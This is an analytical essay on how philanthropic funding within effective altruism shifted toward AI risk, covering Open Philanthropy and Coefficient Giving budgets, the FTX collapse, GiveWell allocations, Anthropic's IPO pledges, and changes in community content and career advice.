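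These sums were too small to change AI's actual share very much, and expectations about the fund's later giving mattered more. Open Philanthropy had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight" as Berger put it, that the fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to work on catastrophic risks. Expecting this money, Open Philanthropy lowered its bar for making grants, which led it to help fund the purchase of Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford that critics mocked as a castle for effective altruists. After FTX collapsed, the grant would no longer have qualified, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell the building.

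FTX collapsed in November 2022. Some grantees never received money they had been counting on, and others had to return money they had already been given. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees working on AI, biosecurity or longtermist community-building to apply for replacement funding but warned them that its standard for grants was likely to rise.

Open Philanthropy had also paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out what it could afford. Staff ranked nearly every longtermist grant they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and checked how far down the list a sustainable budget would reach. About 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist spending would still have qualified outright, and another 30 percent would have qualified in some circumstances. The budget assumed that longtermist causes would end up with 30 to 50 percent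 of all Open Philanthropy's money, a deliberately cautious range compared with the share in the 2018 plan, which was probably at least 50 percent.

A funder can raise its bar for grants to a cause while giving that cause a larger share of its money. Suppose Open Philanthropy has 20 units to divide between catastrophic risks and other causes, which have equal weights and logarithmic returns, and it expects the Future Fund to add 10 units for catastrophic risks. Each side should get 15 of the 30 units, so Open Philanthropy should give catastrophic risks only 5, a quarter of its money. Once the Future Fund is gone, Open Philanthropy should give them 10, or half. Its recommended share has doubled, but total funding for catastrophic risks has fallen from 15 units to 10, so many grants that used to qualify no longer do. This is roughly the reasoning behind Open Philanthropy's later decision to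 favour catastrophic risks with extra money.

FTX's collapse also left one funder dominant. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Todd (2024) summarised more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior people in the field, and found it plausible that giving $1 billion to an independent foundation could be worth several times as much as giving it to Open Philanthropy. A commenter asked how that could be true unless Open Philanthropy was choosing grants very badly. Todd replied that if the movement had $20 billion to allocate, a second opinion that improved its decisions by 10% would be worth $2 billion. Another reader thought this too optimistic, because the new foundation would often fund things Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway.

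### Why losses hit health harder

Good Ventures was losing money at the same time. Moskovitz still owned a lot of stock in Meta, Facebook's parent company, which fell sharply in 2022. The table sets Open Philanthropy's available assets at 100 for the end of 2021 and compares them with its funding bar for global health and wellbeing. A bar of 1,000x means each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

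| When | Assets | Health bar | Commitment to GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Fell to about 50 | 1,100x to 1,200x in July | $350 million |
| October 2023 | About 67 | Just over 2,000x | $100 million a year for three years |
| December 2025 | Roughly 100 to 113 | About 2,000x | $175 million for 2026 |
| July 2026 | Not published | About 1,000x | $1 billion for 2026 |

The December 2025 figure is an estimate, calculated by applying a reported rise of roughly 50 percent since the end of 2023 to a starting level between 67 and 75.

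*Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro 2022) announced the $350 million allocation, which was $50 million more than the year before. Fifteen months later, the yearly figure was $100 million. GiveWell told its donors that Open Philanthropy still thought as highly of GiveWell's recommendations, but had less money for health and wellbeing because its assets had fallen and it was shifting towards other areas. Open Philanthropy had also promised its own programme officers about 75 percent of what it expected to spend on its other health and wellbeing work in 2024, so GiveWell's allocation was much easier to cut.

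*Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations for the Next Few Years* (Berger and Oehlsen, 2023) gives a deeper reason. Programmes such as malaria prevention can take a lot of money before their value per dollar drops much, and GiveWell's other donors already pay for the best of them. That leaves Open Philanthropy with a large group of grants of similar quality, close to the bar, so a small rise in the bar rules out many of them. Grants against catastrophic risks vary far more in quality, with some well above the bar and some well below, so the same rise affects fewer.

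The formula from earlier shows how this changes AI's share. A funder with a bar b keeps spending on a cause until w ÷ x^η = b, or x = (w ÷ b)^(1/η). Returns diminish more slowly in health, so the table below uses an η of 0.5 for health and 1 for AI. It assumes that both causes have the same bar and start with 100 units each.

| Funding bar | Health gets | AI gets | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles after losses | 25 | 50 | 67% |
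| Stays the same | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Halves after gains | 400 | 200 | 33% |

So a loss of wealth can raise AI's share while cutting its budget in half, and a gain can lower its share while raising its budget. Commitments to GiveWell's recommendations changed by about as much as the table would predict for health. They fell by a factor of 3.5 when the bar nearly doubled, and rose almost sixfold when it halved. Other things changed in those years too, so this doesn't isolate the effect of wealth, but it suggests that some of the shift away from bednets after 2022 had more to do with Meta's share price than with a new argument about AI.

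### Withdrawals in 2024 and growth in 2025

In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of smaller areas even though its assets were recovering. These areas made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants. They included wild animals and invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, according to a person who works on animal welfare. Good Ventures also declined to fund research on whether digital minds could matter morally, and said it would not expand into new causes in the near term.

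Moskovitz explained on the movement's forum that money wasn't the main constraint. He had to defend whatever he funded, he worried about retaliation for his political work, and he didn't want to put limited energy into causes that hadn't convinced him. The direct effect on AI's share was small. If the whole 5 percent had gone unspent, AI's share of about 26 percent in 2024 would have been between 22 and 27 percent, depending on whether the cuts fell on AI or on other causes. But the decision set a higher standard for any grant likely to take up the donors' attention, which made some rejected projects unusually cost-effective for other donors to fund. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre groups working on AI policy.

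AI's share of Coefficient Giving's total rose from about 26 to 35 percent in 2025, although wealth grew that year and, on the pattern above, the share should have fallen. The bar for health grants hardly moved, because newer programmes on lead exposure, economic growth and health research had given staff better grants to fund. The supply of good AI grants was also increasing, and the main constraints were now money and talent rather than a lack of useful research ideas. In response, Coefficient Giving issued a detailed call for proposals, sped up its approval process, and made more than 200 technical safety grants that year.

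The $175 million commitment surprised GiveWell (2025), which had not expected the support to continue past 2025. One reason for it was that by December Good Ventures was richer and wanted to spend faster, but the biggest reason was a new way of comparing Coefficient Giving's estimates with GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains that researchers from both organisations scored a sample of Coefficient Giving's own grants, and Coefficient Giving's staff rated them about three times as highly as GiveWell's staff did. After Coefficient Giving gave both views equal weight and made some smaller corrections, GiveWell's recommendations looked 44 percent better than before.

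### The billion-dollar commitment in 2026

Seven months later Coefficient Giving raised the $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expected Good Ventures and other donors to give more to health in later years. If health programmes will receive $400 million this year and $1.6 billion next year, and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does four times as much good this year as it would next year. A donor who can move money between the years would do the most good by moving $600 million from next year to this year, so that each year gets $1 billion.

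Rapid progress in AI was a secondary reason, although Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the health and wellbeing work, disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. The third reason was that Good Ventures had long wanted to spend faster, and Coefficient Giving was now more willing to agree.

GiveWell was a convenient recipient because it does the research itself and much of the money pays for delivering health programmes, which is easier to expand than advocacy or science. In August Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant to date, $212 million towards bednets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with another $64 million coming from GiveWell. Some of Coefficient Giving's part came from the $1 billion. GiveWell estimates that the 90 million nets will prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. The nets will be distributed between 2027 and 2029, so the grant lowers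 AI's share in 2026 but will do most of its good in later years.

The December announcement allows an estimate of the effect on AI's share. Coefficient Giving expected the original $175 million to be a little over 10 percent of its 2026 giving, so it must have planned to give roughly $1.7 billion. It did not publish how much of that was for AI, but if AI had kept its 2025 share of 35 percent, it would have received about $600 million. The increase for GiveWell then added $825 million to the total.

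| Scenario for 2026 | AI | All causes | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | $600 million | $1.7 billion | 35% |
| Health increase only | $600 million | $2.5 billion | 24% |
| Health increase, and AI grows by a third | $800 million | $2.7 billion | 29% |
| Health increase, and AI reaches $1 billion | $1 billion | $2.9 billion | 34% |

In the third row AI gets $200 million more than planned and still loses 6 points of its share. To stay at 35 percent it would need about $1.04 billion, which is close to what Coefficient Giving now expects to commit. One of the largest increases in AI funding in the movement's history may therefore have done little more than keep pace with bednets and vaccines. (The earlier estimate of 38 percent assumed that the rest of Coefficient Giving's spending had not grown since 2025, which the December plan suggests it had.)

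Health's share could grow again. By Coefficient Giving's conversion, its new bar is about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, while GiveWell's bar is still 6 times. If GiveWell doesn't lower its bar, its weakest grants will look better than Coefficient Giving's weakest, and Coefficient Giving says it would then consider raising its own bar or sending GiveWell more money. It also warns that its decision relies on future money that depends on "some extremely volatile assets" and may never arrive.

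### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their stakes, though nothing legally compels them to. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values that promise at $112 billion, about 14 times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, the promise appeared to be worth $37.8 billion. If the share price halved, it would be worth $56 billion.

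Little of this money can have affected AI's share in 2026. Companies that go public usually impose a lock-up, a period when insiders may not sell, and many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some got money earlier, because in February the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of stock.

Gifts may also take time to reach a cause. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, charitable accounts in which an employee can deposit shares, take the tax deduction at once and recommend grants later, with no deadline. A $10 million deposit in 2027 would therefore appear as a donation that year even if the employee didn't choose a charity until 2032. Adam Nash, who runs one of the providers, expects these donors to give more quickly than earlier generations because they can see what AI is already doing.

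Anthropic adds its own stock when employees donate theirs. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that roughly half of the staff take part in donation matching and that early hires could get three dollars from the company for each dollar they gave. Such a match gives early employees unusually strong influence over AI's share. If an early hire gives $1 million to AI safety with that match, and a newer colleague gives $1 million to bednets with an assumed match of one to one, AI gets $4 million and bednets get $2 million, so two-thirds of the money goes to AI.

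Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the flotation price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund may not pay for AI safety, since Anthropic says much of its safety research will continue inside the company. One possible use it names is helping people cope with AI's effects on jobs, which would loosely count as AI spending but wouldn't reduce existential risk.

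The donors' own preferences mostly have to be inferred. Dario Amodei wrote about his own donations for GiveWell's blog in 2010, and he and at least two colleagues have taken Giving What We Can's pledge. Ben Mann, another founder, described himself as an effective altruist in 2019. Nearly 30 employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. But Dario and Daniela Amodei have distanced themselves from effective altruism, and at least one founder plans to donate to a government savings programme for American children. Employees have also given about $400,000 to the campaigns of four politicians, some of whom have made AI safety a cause. None of this shows what share of the donors' giving would go to AI risk. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, expects much new support for animals, and Transformer points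 out that donors who rely on GiveWell or Coefficient Giving could end up paying for bednets.

Uncertainty about the founders' preferences matters more than most of the disagreements in the surveys. If the founders gave away 5 percent of the $112 billion each year, they would give $5.6 billion, nearly four times what the whole movement gave in 2025. With another $3 billion a year from existing donors, a third of it for AI, AI's share of the total would be 25 percent if the founders put 20 percent of their giving into AI, 44 percent if they put in 50 percent, and 64 percent if they put in 80 percent. These few people's choices would change AI's share by more than leaders' average recommendations changed between 2019 and 2024.

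### How fast a field can use money

A donor who wants AI risk to get most of the money may be unable to spend it that way at first, because the field's absorptive capacity (how quickly it can use money well) is limited. That capacity depends on how many capable people want to do the work, whether anyone can manage them, and whether funders have enough staff to tell good proposals from bad ones.

A shortage of grantmakers has already limited giving to AI safety. Open Philanthropy's giving to catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff who ran those programmes only doubled, and Berger concluded that it had hired too slowly. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving had three people investigating technical safety grants, and it gave $157 million in that field that year, or about $52 million per person. At that rate, placing half of the founders' hypothetical $5.6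 billion would take 54 people, and probably only 30 to 60 people in the world now do this work seriously. Larger grants would help, since a $160 million award doesn't take 160 times as long to assess as a $1 million one, but somebody must first build an organisation that can use that much money.

Another limit is how fast the field can grow. Open Philanthropy once estimated growth of 50 percent a year for catastrophic-risk grants. Even at that rate, a field that can use $1 billion well today would need four years before it could use $5 billion. Health can expand sooner, although that also takes effort. GiveWell increased its research team from 38 people to 79 in two years, and in 2026 it expects its grants to more than double.

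This difference could make AI's actual share lower than donors want. For example, a group might plan to give $5 billion a year, 60 percent of it to AI, but find only $1.5 billion of good AI grants in the first year. If it gives the planned $2 billion to other causes and saves the rest, AI gets 43 percent of that year's donations. Someone who looked only at the grants would wrongly conclude that the donors preferred other causes.

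One response is to give before the large sums arrive. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, imagined a charity that will raise $1 million this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would increase this year's budget by about 10% but next year's by only 1%, and giving it now could help the charity prepare for the larger budget. The argument is sound if the $10 million comes. After the Future Fund opened, people left jobs and started organisations, counting on money that vanished within a year. Anthropic is a real business, and Kaufman doubts that anyone could claw back gifts of legitimately earned stock as happened with FTX's grants. But its share price can still fall before the donors give, so it is much safer for a charity to hire with money it already has than to rely on a pledge.

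### When AI wealth pays AI's watchdogs

Some of the groups that could best use the new money have a reason to refuse it. They test AI companies' models, check the companies' safety claims or lobby for laws to restrain them, and donors who hold Anthropic stock gain or lose money depending on what these groups find. A law that reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth would also reduce the founders' pledge by about $11 billion. Even a well-meaning donor might then conclude that supporting the law was a poor use of charitable money.

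Coefficient Giving faces a version of the problem, because Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit, which they have not named, so that they would not profit personally. But if the nonprofit still holds the stock, the money available for good causes still rises and falls with Anthropic's value. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal alone can't prove that, because a funder with no stake might also turn the group down if it disagreed with the strategy.

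Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, led the writing of a company policy that calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. He has acknowledged the difficulty that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported that groups that could receive the money have very different rules about donations. METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions, and it has turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have published no policy on gifts from the companies' employees.

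Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and critic of effective altruism, also sees an advantage in these donors. He would be enthusiastic about Anthropic's staff using their money to improve their own industry, because they understand it far better than they do distant health systems. He also thinks companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless something holds the whole industry accountable, and a watchdog that depends on the industry's shareholders is badly placed to do that.

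Money made from Anthropic creates a bigger conflict of interest for groups that audit AI companies or campaign for strict laws than for technical researchers. The most likely effect is to change which AI work that money funds, so donors without AI stock can do more good by funding the audits and campaigns. The conflict could also hold down AI's share of total giving, because a malaria charity can accept gifts that a careful watchdog would refuse to protect the credibility of its findings about Anthropic.

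## How community norms and organisations moved the share

Probably few people in the movement calculate marginal values for themselves. Most learn which causes matter from courses, conferences, career advisers and colleagues, and a few people decide what the courses and conferences cover. These decisions move little money at first, but they influence who joins, what newcomers believe, and where they later work and give.

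### Changing causes, respecting causes and deferring

Members tend to admire someone who gives up a favourite cause for a better one. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Moderation and Content*, a policy on how to present the movement's ideas, justifies this flexibility by saying that staff are more confident in principles such as scope sensitivity (caring more about a problem the more individuals it affects) than in most particular projects, and that they expect their best guess about projects to change. So far this readiness to switch has mostly helped AI, since people tracked through the EA Survey moved towards it far more often than away from it.

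An open-minded method of choosing causes can still heavily favour one of them. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) compares the movement with Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs whichever companies it expects to make the most money. MacAskill believes that about 90 percent of Y Combinator's recent companies focus on AI, though the only primary source he found gave a figure of over half.

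Respect for several causes slows the concentration of giving on AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism does not filter posts on its forum by cause, and it tries to vary its conference talks enough that most people find some that interest them. If leaders treated animal advocates as people who had not yet understood AI, many of those advocates would leave, and the movement would lose some of the people most likely to object if AI received too large a share of giving.

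Members also defer to people they think are better informed, which is often sensible because a donor who can't judge alignment research has little choice but to trust someone who can. Before the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, the Centre sent invitees an anonymous survey asking how much their organisation ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy in setting its priorities, on a scale from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). The average answer was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for deference to the Centre itself. Only 23 of the 45 people sent the survey replied, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

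These answers show that many leaders saw Open Philanthropy as a considerable influence on their priorities, but they don't show why. An organisation might follow Open Philanthropy because it respects the funder's research or because it needs the grant. By August 2022 the Centre had received over $34.7 million from Open Philanthropy, according to *Centre for Effective Altruism*, an entry in the forum's wiki. 80,000 Hours had received over $20 million from it by 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *80,000 Hours*. Some invitees worked at Open Philanthropy, so "deferring" to it may just have been part of their jobs.

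Open Philanthropy funded several causes, so a score of 4.4 does not mean that it was pushing everyone towards AI. But it had recently decided to favour catastrophic risks with extra money, so organisations that followed its lead would have moved towards those risks too.

When organisations defer to others, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose ten organisations would each give AI 20 percent of the movement's money on their own judgement, while the funder they share would give it 60 percent. If each gives the funder's opinion as much weight as its own, all ten will recommend 40 percent, although none reached that figure independently. In 2023, some of the movement's leaders were asked what mistakes it might be making. Three mentioned relying too much on Open Philanthropy or too few funders, and three mentioned swinging too hard towards AI safety.

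### The 2018 handbook

In May 2018 the Centre released the second edition of its *Effective Altruism Handbook*, an online collection of essays and talks. Max Dalton, who ran the Centre from 2019 to 2023, compiled it with Stefan Schubert. In *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition* (2018), Dalton hoped the handbook would become a reference point for newcomers and a summary for local groups to share.

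Two days later a commenter objected that AI took up 45.7 percent of the pages on causes. More than half the text in each of the articles on animals and global poverty covered reasons not to choose that cause. Yet only 16 percent of EA Survey respondents had called AI their top priority. Among those working full-time for non-profits, 11 percent chose AI and 44 percent chose global poverty. The commenter felt that the Centre was using its strong position to pass off its own view as the community's consensus.

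Another reader replied with a count of staff at 17 organisations that had recently posted updates in the movement's newsletter. Of the 189 staff, 124 (66 percent) worked for groups focused mainly on the far future, 22 percent for groups focused on global poverty and 12 percent for groups focused on animals. The reader thought most of the far-future staff worked on AI, so giving AI 45 percent of the pages did not look wildly wrong as a picture of what full-time members did.

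That count depended heavily on how the reader classified organisations. The 124 far-future staff included 36 at Open Philanthropy, which also funded health and animal welfare, and the Centre, whose neutrality was disputed. Without those two organisations, the far-future share falls to 58 percent. Others pointed out that the list left out the Good Food Institute and the Humane League, and that a development charity or government department has no reason to send updates to the movement's newsletter, even if it employs committed effective altruists. The reader agreed that headcount probably shouldn't decide how much space each cause got.

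Dalton gave two explanations for the emphasis on AI. He said AI risk was unfamiliar and easy to misunderstand, so it needed more articles than bednets did. He also said the selection reflected the Centre's best guess that people should focus on improving the long-term future. The first reason is a good one, but a newcomer who sees three articles on AI and one on poverty can't tell whether the editors think AI is harder to explain or more important.

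Dalton apologised for not consulting more widely and revised the handbook that month. The new version made clearer that it was the Centre's own project. He also planned a third edition with more articles, which the Centre then postponed during a change of leadership. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we’ve made* lists the second edition as one of several failures to represent the movement's causes fairly:

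- In 2015 and 2016, EA Global, the movement's main conference, had weak content on animal advocacy. The organisers did not work in that field and had not sought enough advice from people who did.
- From late 2017 to early 2021, the reading list on the movement's main website covered several longtermist causes but not global poverty, the most popular cause in the EA Survey at the time.
- From early 2021 until 2022, an advanced online course covered AI and biological risks but gave less attention to global health and animals.

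Most of these errors favoured longtermist causes, which suggests that the staff's own views influenced what they noticed.

The dispute over the handbook's balance continued after the third edition appeared. A staff member who had worked on it counted three near-term sections, four longtermist sections (including one on careers) and one neutral section. A critic replied that most of the essential readings in the near-term sections taught general ways of thinking, while those in the longtermist sections argued for longtermist work.

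### Setting the mix of causes

In October 2022 the Centre published percentages for its courses and conferences, which made its choices easier to criticise. In the table below, the columns headed "causes only" give the Centre's figures, and the other columns give those figures recalculated to include general material.

| Topic | Introductory material, causes only | Introductory material, all content | 2022 conferences, causes only | 2022 conferences, all content |
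|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles and other general topics | – | 33% | – | 54% |
| Existential risk, especially AI and pandemics | 50% | 33% | 50% | 23% |
| Global development | 20% | 13% | 20% | 9% |
| Animal welfare | 15% | 10% | 20% | 9% |
| Other causes | 15% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

There is no separate figure for AI. Leaders wanted roughly 60 percent of spending on longtermist causes to go to AI. If AI made up a similar share of the material on existential risk, it would account for about 30 percent of the introductory material on causes, well below its 45.7 percent in the 2018 handbook.

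The Centre arrived at its split by balancing three aims. It wanted to explain each cause properly, which favoured AI because the argument for it takes longer to explain. It also wanted to represent people heavily involved in the movement, including its founders, its most engaged members and people who study how to compare causes. Based on rough research, staff believed that each of these groups would, on average, give over half of the movement's future resources to existential risk. Finally, the Centre did not want to imply that everyone should reach the same conclusion. This aim lowered the share for existential risk, because students could reasonably assume that teachers favoured a cause that took up 80 percent of a course, however often the teachers told them to make up their own minds.

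The weakest part of this reasoning is the choice of whose views to represent. Dalton guessed that 70 to 80 percent of expert opinion favoured longtermist or existential-risk work, and he wanted someone to survey everyone who had spent more than a year thinking carefully about how to compare causes. He tried more than once to commission such a survey but failed. Critics doubted that it would help, because people who spend a year on the question are likely to find the answer hard and enjoy unusual arguments. Someone who heard about effective altruism in 2013 and immediately started working on poverty would be less likely to count as an expert. One critic compared such a poll to asking philosophers of religion whether God exists.

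A policy based on the views of engaged members can also reinforce itself. Suppose a course begins with equal numbers of people who favour existential risk and people who favour other causes. The course appeals more to the first group, so 30 percent of them become highly engaged, compared with 20 percent of the others. People who favour existential risk then make up 60 percent of the highly engaged graduates, although nobody has changed their mind. If the organisers match the next course's content to these graduates' views, it will lean further towards existential risk. The Centre knew that engaged members had been selected in this way. Its rule against implying a preferred answer only partly counteracts the process.

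In *CEA's Approach to Moderation and Content Curation*, Dalton (2023) acknowledged that the Centre's staff often favoured longtermism and that asking their own networks for advice would not remove the bias. He also doubted that anyone could represent what "effective altruism" thinks, because its members hold different views. This is a good reason to publish the percentages, since readers can then correct for a known slant.

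### 80,000 Hours concentrates on advanced AI

A policy of balancing causes applies only to the organisation that adopts it. In March 2025, the career adviser 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well (Bowerman 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It already ranked AI first, but had continued to research and promote careers in many other causes.

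80,000 Hours gave three main reasons. AI companies could plausibly build such systems by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms were still open to influence. And it had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well alongside everything else.

The last reason explains why the change affected some services more than others. Advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, and listing a job in another field takes little time away from finding AI jobs. But an article about nuclear weapons takes time that its author could have spent on one about AI. 80,000 Hours therefore planned almost no new articles unrelated to AI, but it kept its old material online and continued to list jobs in other fields, with a higher bar.

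Bowerman acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected. He called the decision a bet that might fail, and suggested that others could set up career services for biosecurity and nuclear security. Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers already advised people on work outside AI.

A commenter called Rocky liked the new direction but wanted a new organisation to pursue it, with at least a lean version of the old service keeping the 80,000 Hours name. Thirteen years of work had made that name trusted and prominent in search results, which smaller groups could not quickly match. Rocky also argued that if transformative AI was only five years away, the world needed nuclear and biosecurity experts doing their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecasts.

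80,000 Hours replied that a separate website was still possible but would not settle what to do with its existing staff and website. The existing site did not convey how urgent the organisation thought AI was, and leaving it unchanged would have misrepresented its views. This is a fair answer to the charge of abandoning neutrality, because an adviser who thinks one problem is far more pressing than others should tell people so. The reply is less convincing on the loss to other causes. A trusted adviser to people undecided between causes is hard to replace, and some of those people might have ended up working on AI.

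Others criticised the process. *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a post by a young newcomer, accepts that the change may be justified but objects to a lack of transparency and community input. Another commenter wanted a public commitment to return to a broader focus if, for instance, AI investment fell below some level or models failed to reach a chosen benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours planned to identify signs that would make it reconsider, but its announcement set no such threshold. A third commenter worried about 80,000 Hours' reputation if AI progress stalled, which it has not so far.

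The decision's effect on AI's share of the movement's resources is hard to measure because it mainly affects people, who may take years to change jobs, and moves no grants directly. If another adviser takes on the people who would have gone into biosecurity or animal welfare, those causes may lose little. Donors also have a new reason to fund career advice for those causes, since much less is now available. If they do, an organisation's move into AI could raise what other causes receive.

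### Separating AI safety from the movement

People who wanted more work on AI did not necessarily want effective altruism's name on it. The leaders surveyed in 2023 rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| AI safety should include many more people who are not into effective altruism | 5.7 |
| Most effective altruism outreach should discuss AI safety | 5.6 |
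| Most AI safety outreach should leave out effective altruism's ideas and assumptions | 5.4 |
| Top universities should have separate student groups for the two | 5.4 |
| Principles such as scope sensitivity should be a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 |
| The movement should promote AI safety more than its other ideas | 4.5 |

They wanted effective altruists to hear about AI, but they did not think people concerned about AI needed to hear about effective altruism. A student worried about dangerous AI systems may have no interest in donating to malaria charities, and shouldn't need that interest to join.

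In 2024 leaders still strongly favoured separate student groups and unbranded outreach. Moss and Sleegers found a significant change in only one answer. Support for promoting AI above other ideas had fallen by more than a point, and respondents now leaned slightly against it on average. The p-value was 0.002, so if the two groups had the same views, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about once in 500 surveys. This is fairly strong evidence of a difference even after allowing for several comparisons, but the change in the guest list could explain the fall.

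Justen and colleagues report that a majority of the AI safety experts surveyed in 2023 also wanted most effective altruism organisations working on AI safety to drop the movement's label. Yet most thought that contact with effective altruism improved people's AI safety work, for example by encouraging them to take risks seriously and choose priorities carefully. They listed harms too, including an association with cultishness and a tendency to direct promising researchers towards abstract problems. The Centre's staff chose whom to ask, so experts who thought the movement was bad for the field were less likely to be included.

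AI safety organisations also existed years before anyone coined the term "effective altruism", which weakens the idea that the field belongs to the movement. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the field to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005. Its early ideas came largely from transhumanists, who welcome technology that transforms human beings, and later from rationalists, who try to improve how they reason. Effective altruists became more influential in the 2010s. Critics have called the field a near-monoculture, which is a reason to recruit people with other backgrounds.

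If AI safety split from effective altruism, AI's share of effective altruist giving could fall without anyone becoming less worried about AI. Suppose the movement gives $150 million a year, including $50 million to AI. If donors who give $30 million of the AI money stop calling themselves effective altruists and join an independent AI safety movement, the share falls from 33 to 17 percent, although every grant stays the same. Support for AI in surveys of members would fall in a similar way if the people who most favoured it left.

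### MacAskill's proposal for the age of advanced AI

By October 2025 MacAskill thought the separation had gone too far. AI safety groups were displacing effective altruism groups on many campuses, and some people working on AI saw effective altruism as a fading movement that had served its purpose. Others wanted it to return to global health, animals and charitable giving. MacAskill proposed instead that it keep those causes and take on a much wider set of problems related to advanced AI.

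Some of these are existential risks, such as a small group using AI to seize power or people gradually losing control of their institutions. Others include the welfare and legal rights of AI systems, how AI systems should behave towards users, and who should govern space. MacAskill suggested rough targets:

- At least 30 percent of the content of the movement's courses should concern causes beyond global health, animals, AI safety and biological risk.
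- About half of its online public debate should be about how society can cope with advanced AI.
- About 15 percent of its people should work mainly on causes outside the traditional ones, rising over time to 30 percent or more.

None of these targets is a share of donations, and meeting them could reduce the share of people working on conventional AI safety. Suppose 27 of every 100 people in the movement work on AI safety, and 15 people move into the newer causes from all existing ones in proportion to their size. The number working on AI safety would fall to about 23, but if all the newer work concerns AI, the total working on AI would rise to about 38. People who think AI has too much influence on the movement could object to this plan, and so could people who think the movement neglects the danger of AI takeover.

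MacAskill mainly argues that the newer causes are important and neglected. Technical AI safety researchers have fellowships to train them, and some companies can start them on roughly $1 million a year including shares, while campaigners earn far less and get more abuse. Someone who enters a neglected field may therefore add more than another safety researcher would. But few organisations in the newer causes are ready to hire, so he expects many people to pursue other careers first and switch later. People who think an AI takeover is very likely have less reason to accept his plan, because they think little else matters as much as preventing it.

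He also thinks the movement should now concentrate more on choosing well than on growing. As a simplified model he writes

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where V is the good done, K is money, L is labour, and A stands for the movement's culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent α sets the relative importance of money and labour. If money and labour both double, V doubles, so a 10 percent improvement in A does twice as much good as before. MacAskill expects much more money from people whose wealth comes from AI, which makes wrong priorities more costly. The formula assumes that the movement can use twice the resources equally well, and he notes that in practice returns diminish.

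His argument about student groups depends on timing. A 20-year-old who joins today may need three years before contributing much to AI safety, which could be too late if advanced AI comes very soon. Work on how to run a society that already has advanced AI would still be useful then. He accepts that AI safety groups benefit from a boom in interest that a general group might miss, so his best guess is that universities should have both kinds of group where possible, with some shared events.

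Nick Laing, replying to the post, thought MacAskill gave too much weight to new ideas and too little to work already under way. GiveWell had raised a record $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and campaigners had made impressive progress against factory farming. Persuading people to change fields again after they have spent years building skills and contacts can waste much of that effort.

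MacAskill answered that he expected more change in the next two decades than in the last couple of centuries, so priorities that were right before that period would probably not stay right throughout it. He worried that members said they put principles first but in practice protected the causes they already had. The disagreement depends partly on how long it takes to switch causes. If an animal welfare researcher would do twice as much good in an AI-related field but needs three years to retrain, moving does more good overall only after six years. The researcher therefore has good reason to move if they expect transformative AI in fifteen years, but not if they expect it in three.

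## Were the shifts too large, too small or overstated?

Some critics say the movement's turn towards AI was too large, some say it was too small, and others say it mostly didn't happen. They are often answering different questions: whether the share of giving that went to AI was sensible on the evidence donors had, whether it turned out to be right, whether it was chosen by a good process, and whether the money went to the right grants. The answers can differ, for example when a handful of people reach the right share by a bad process.

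### The complaint that AI displaced the poor

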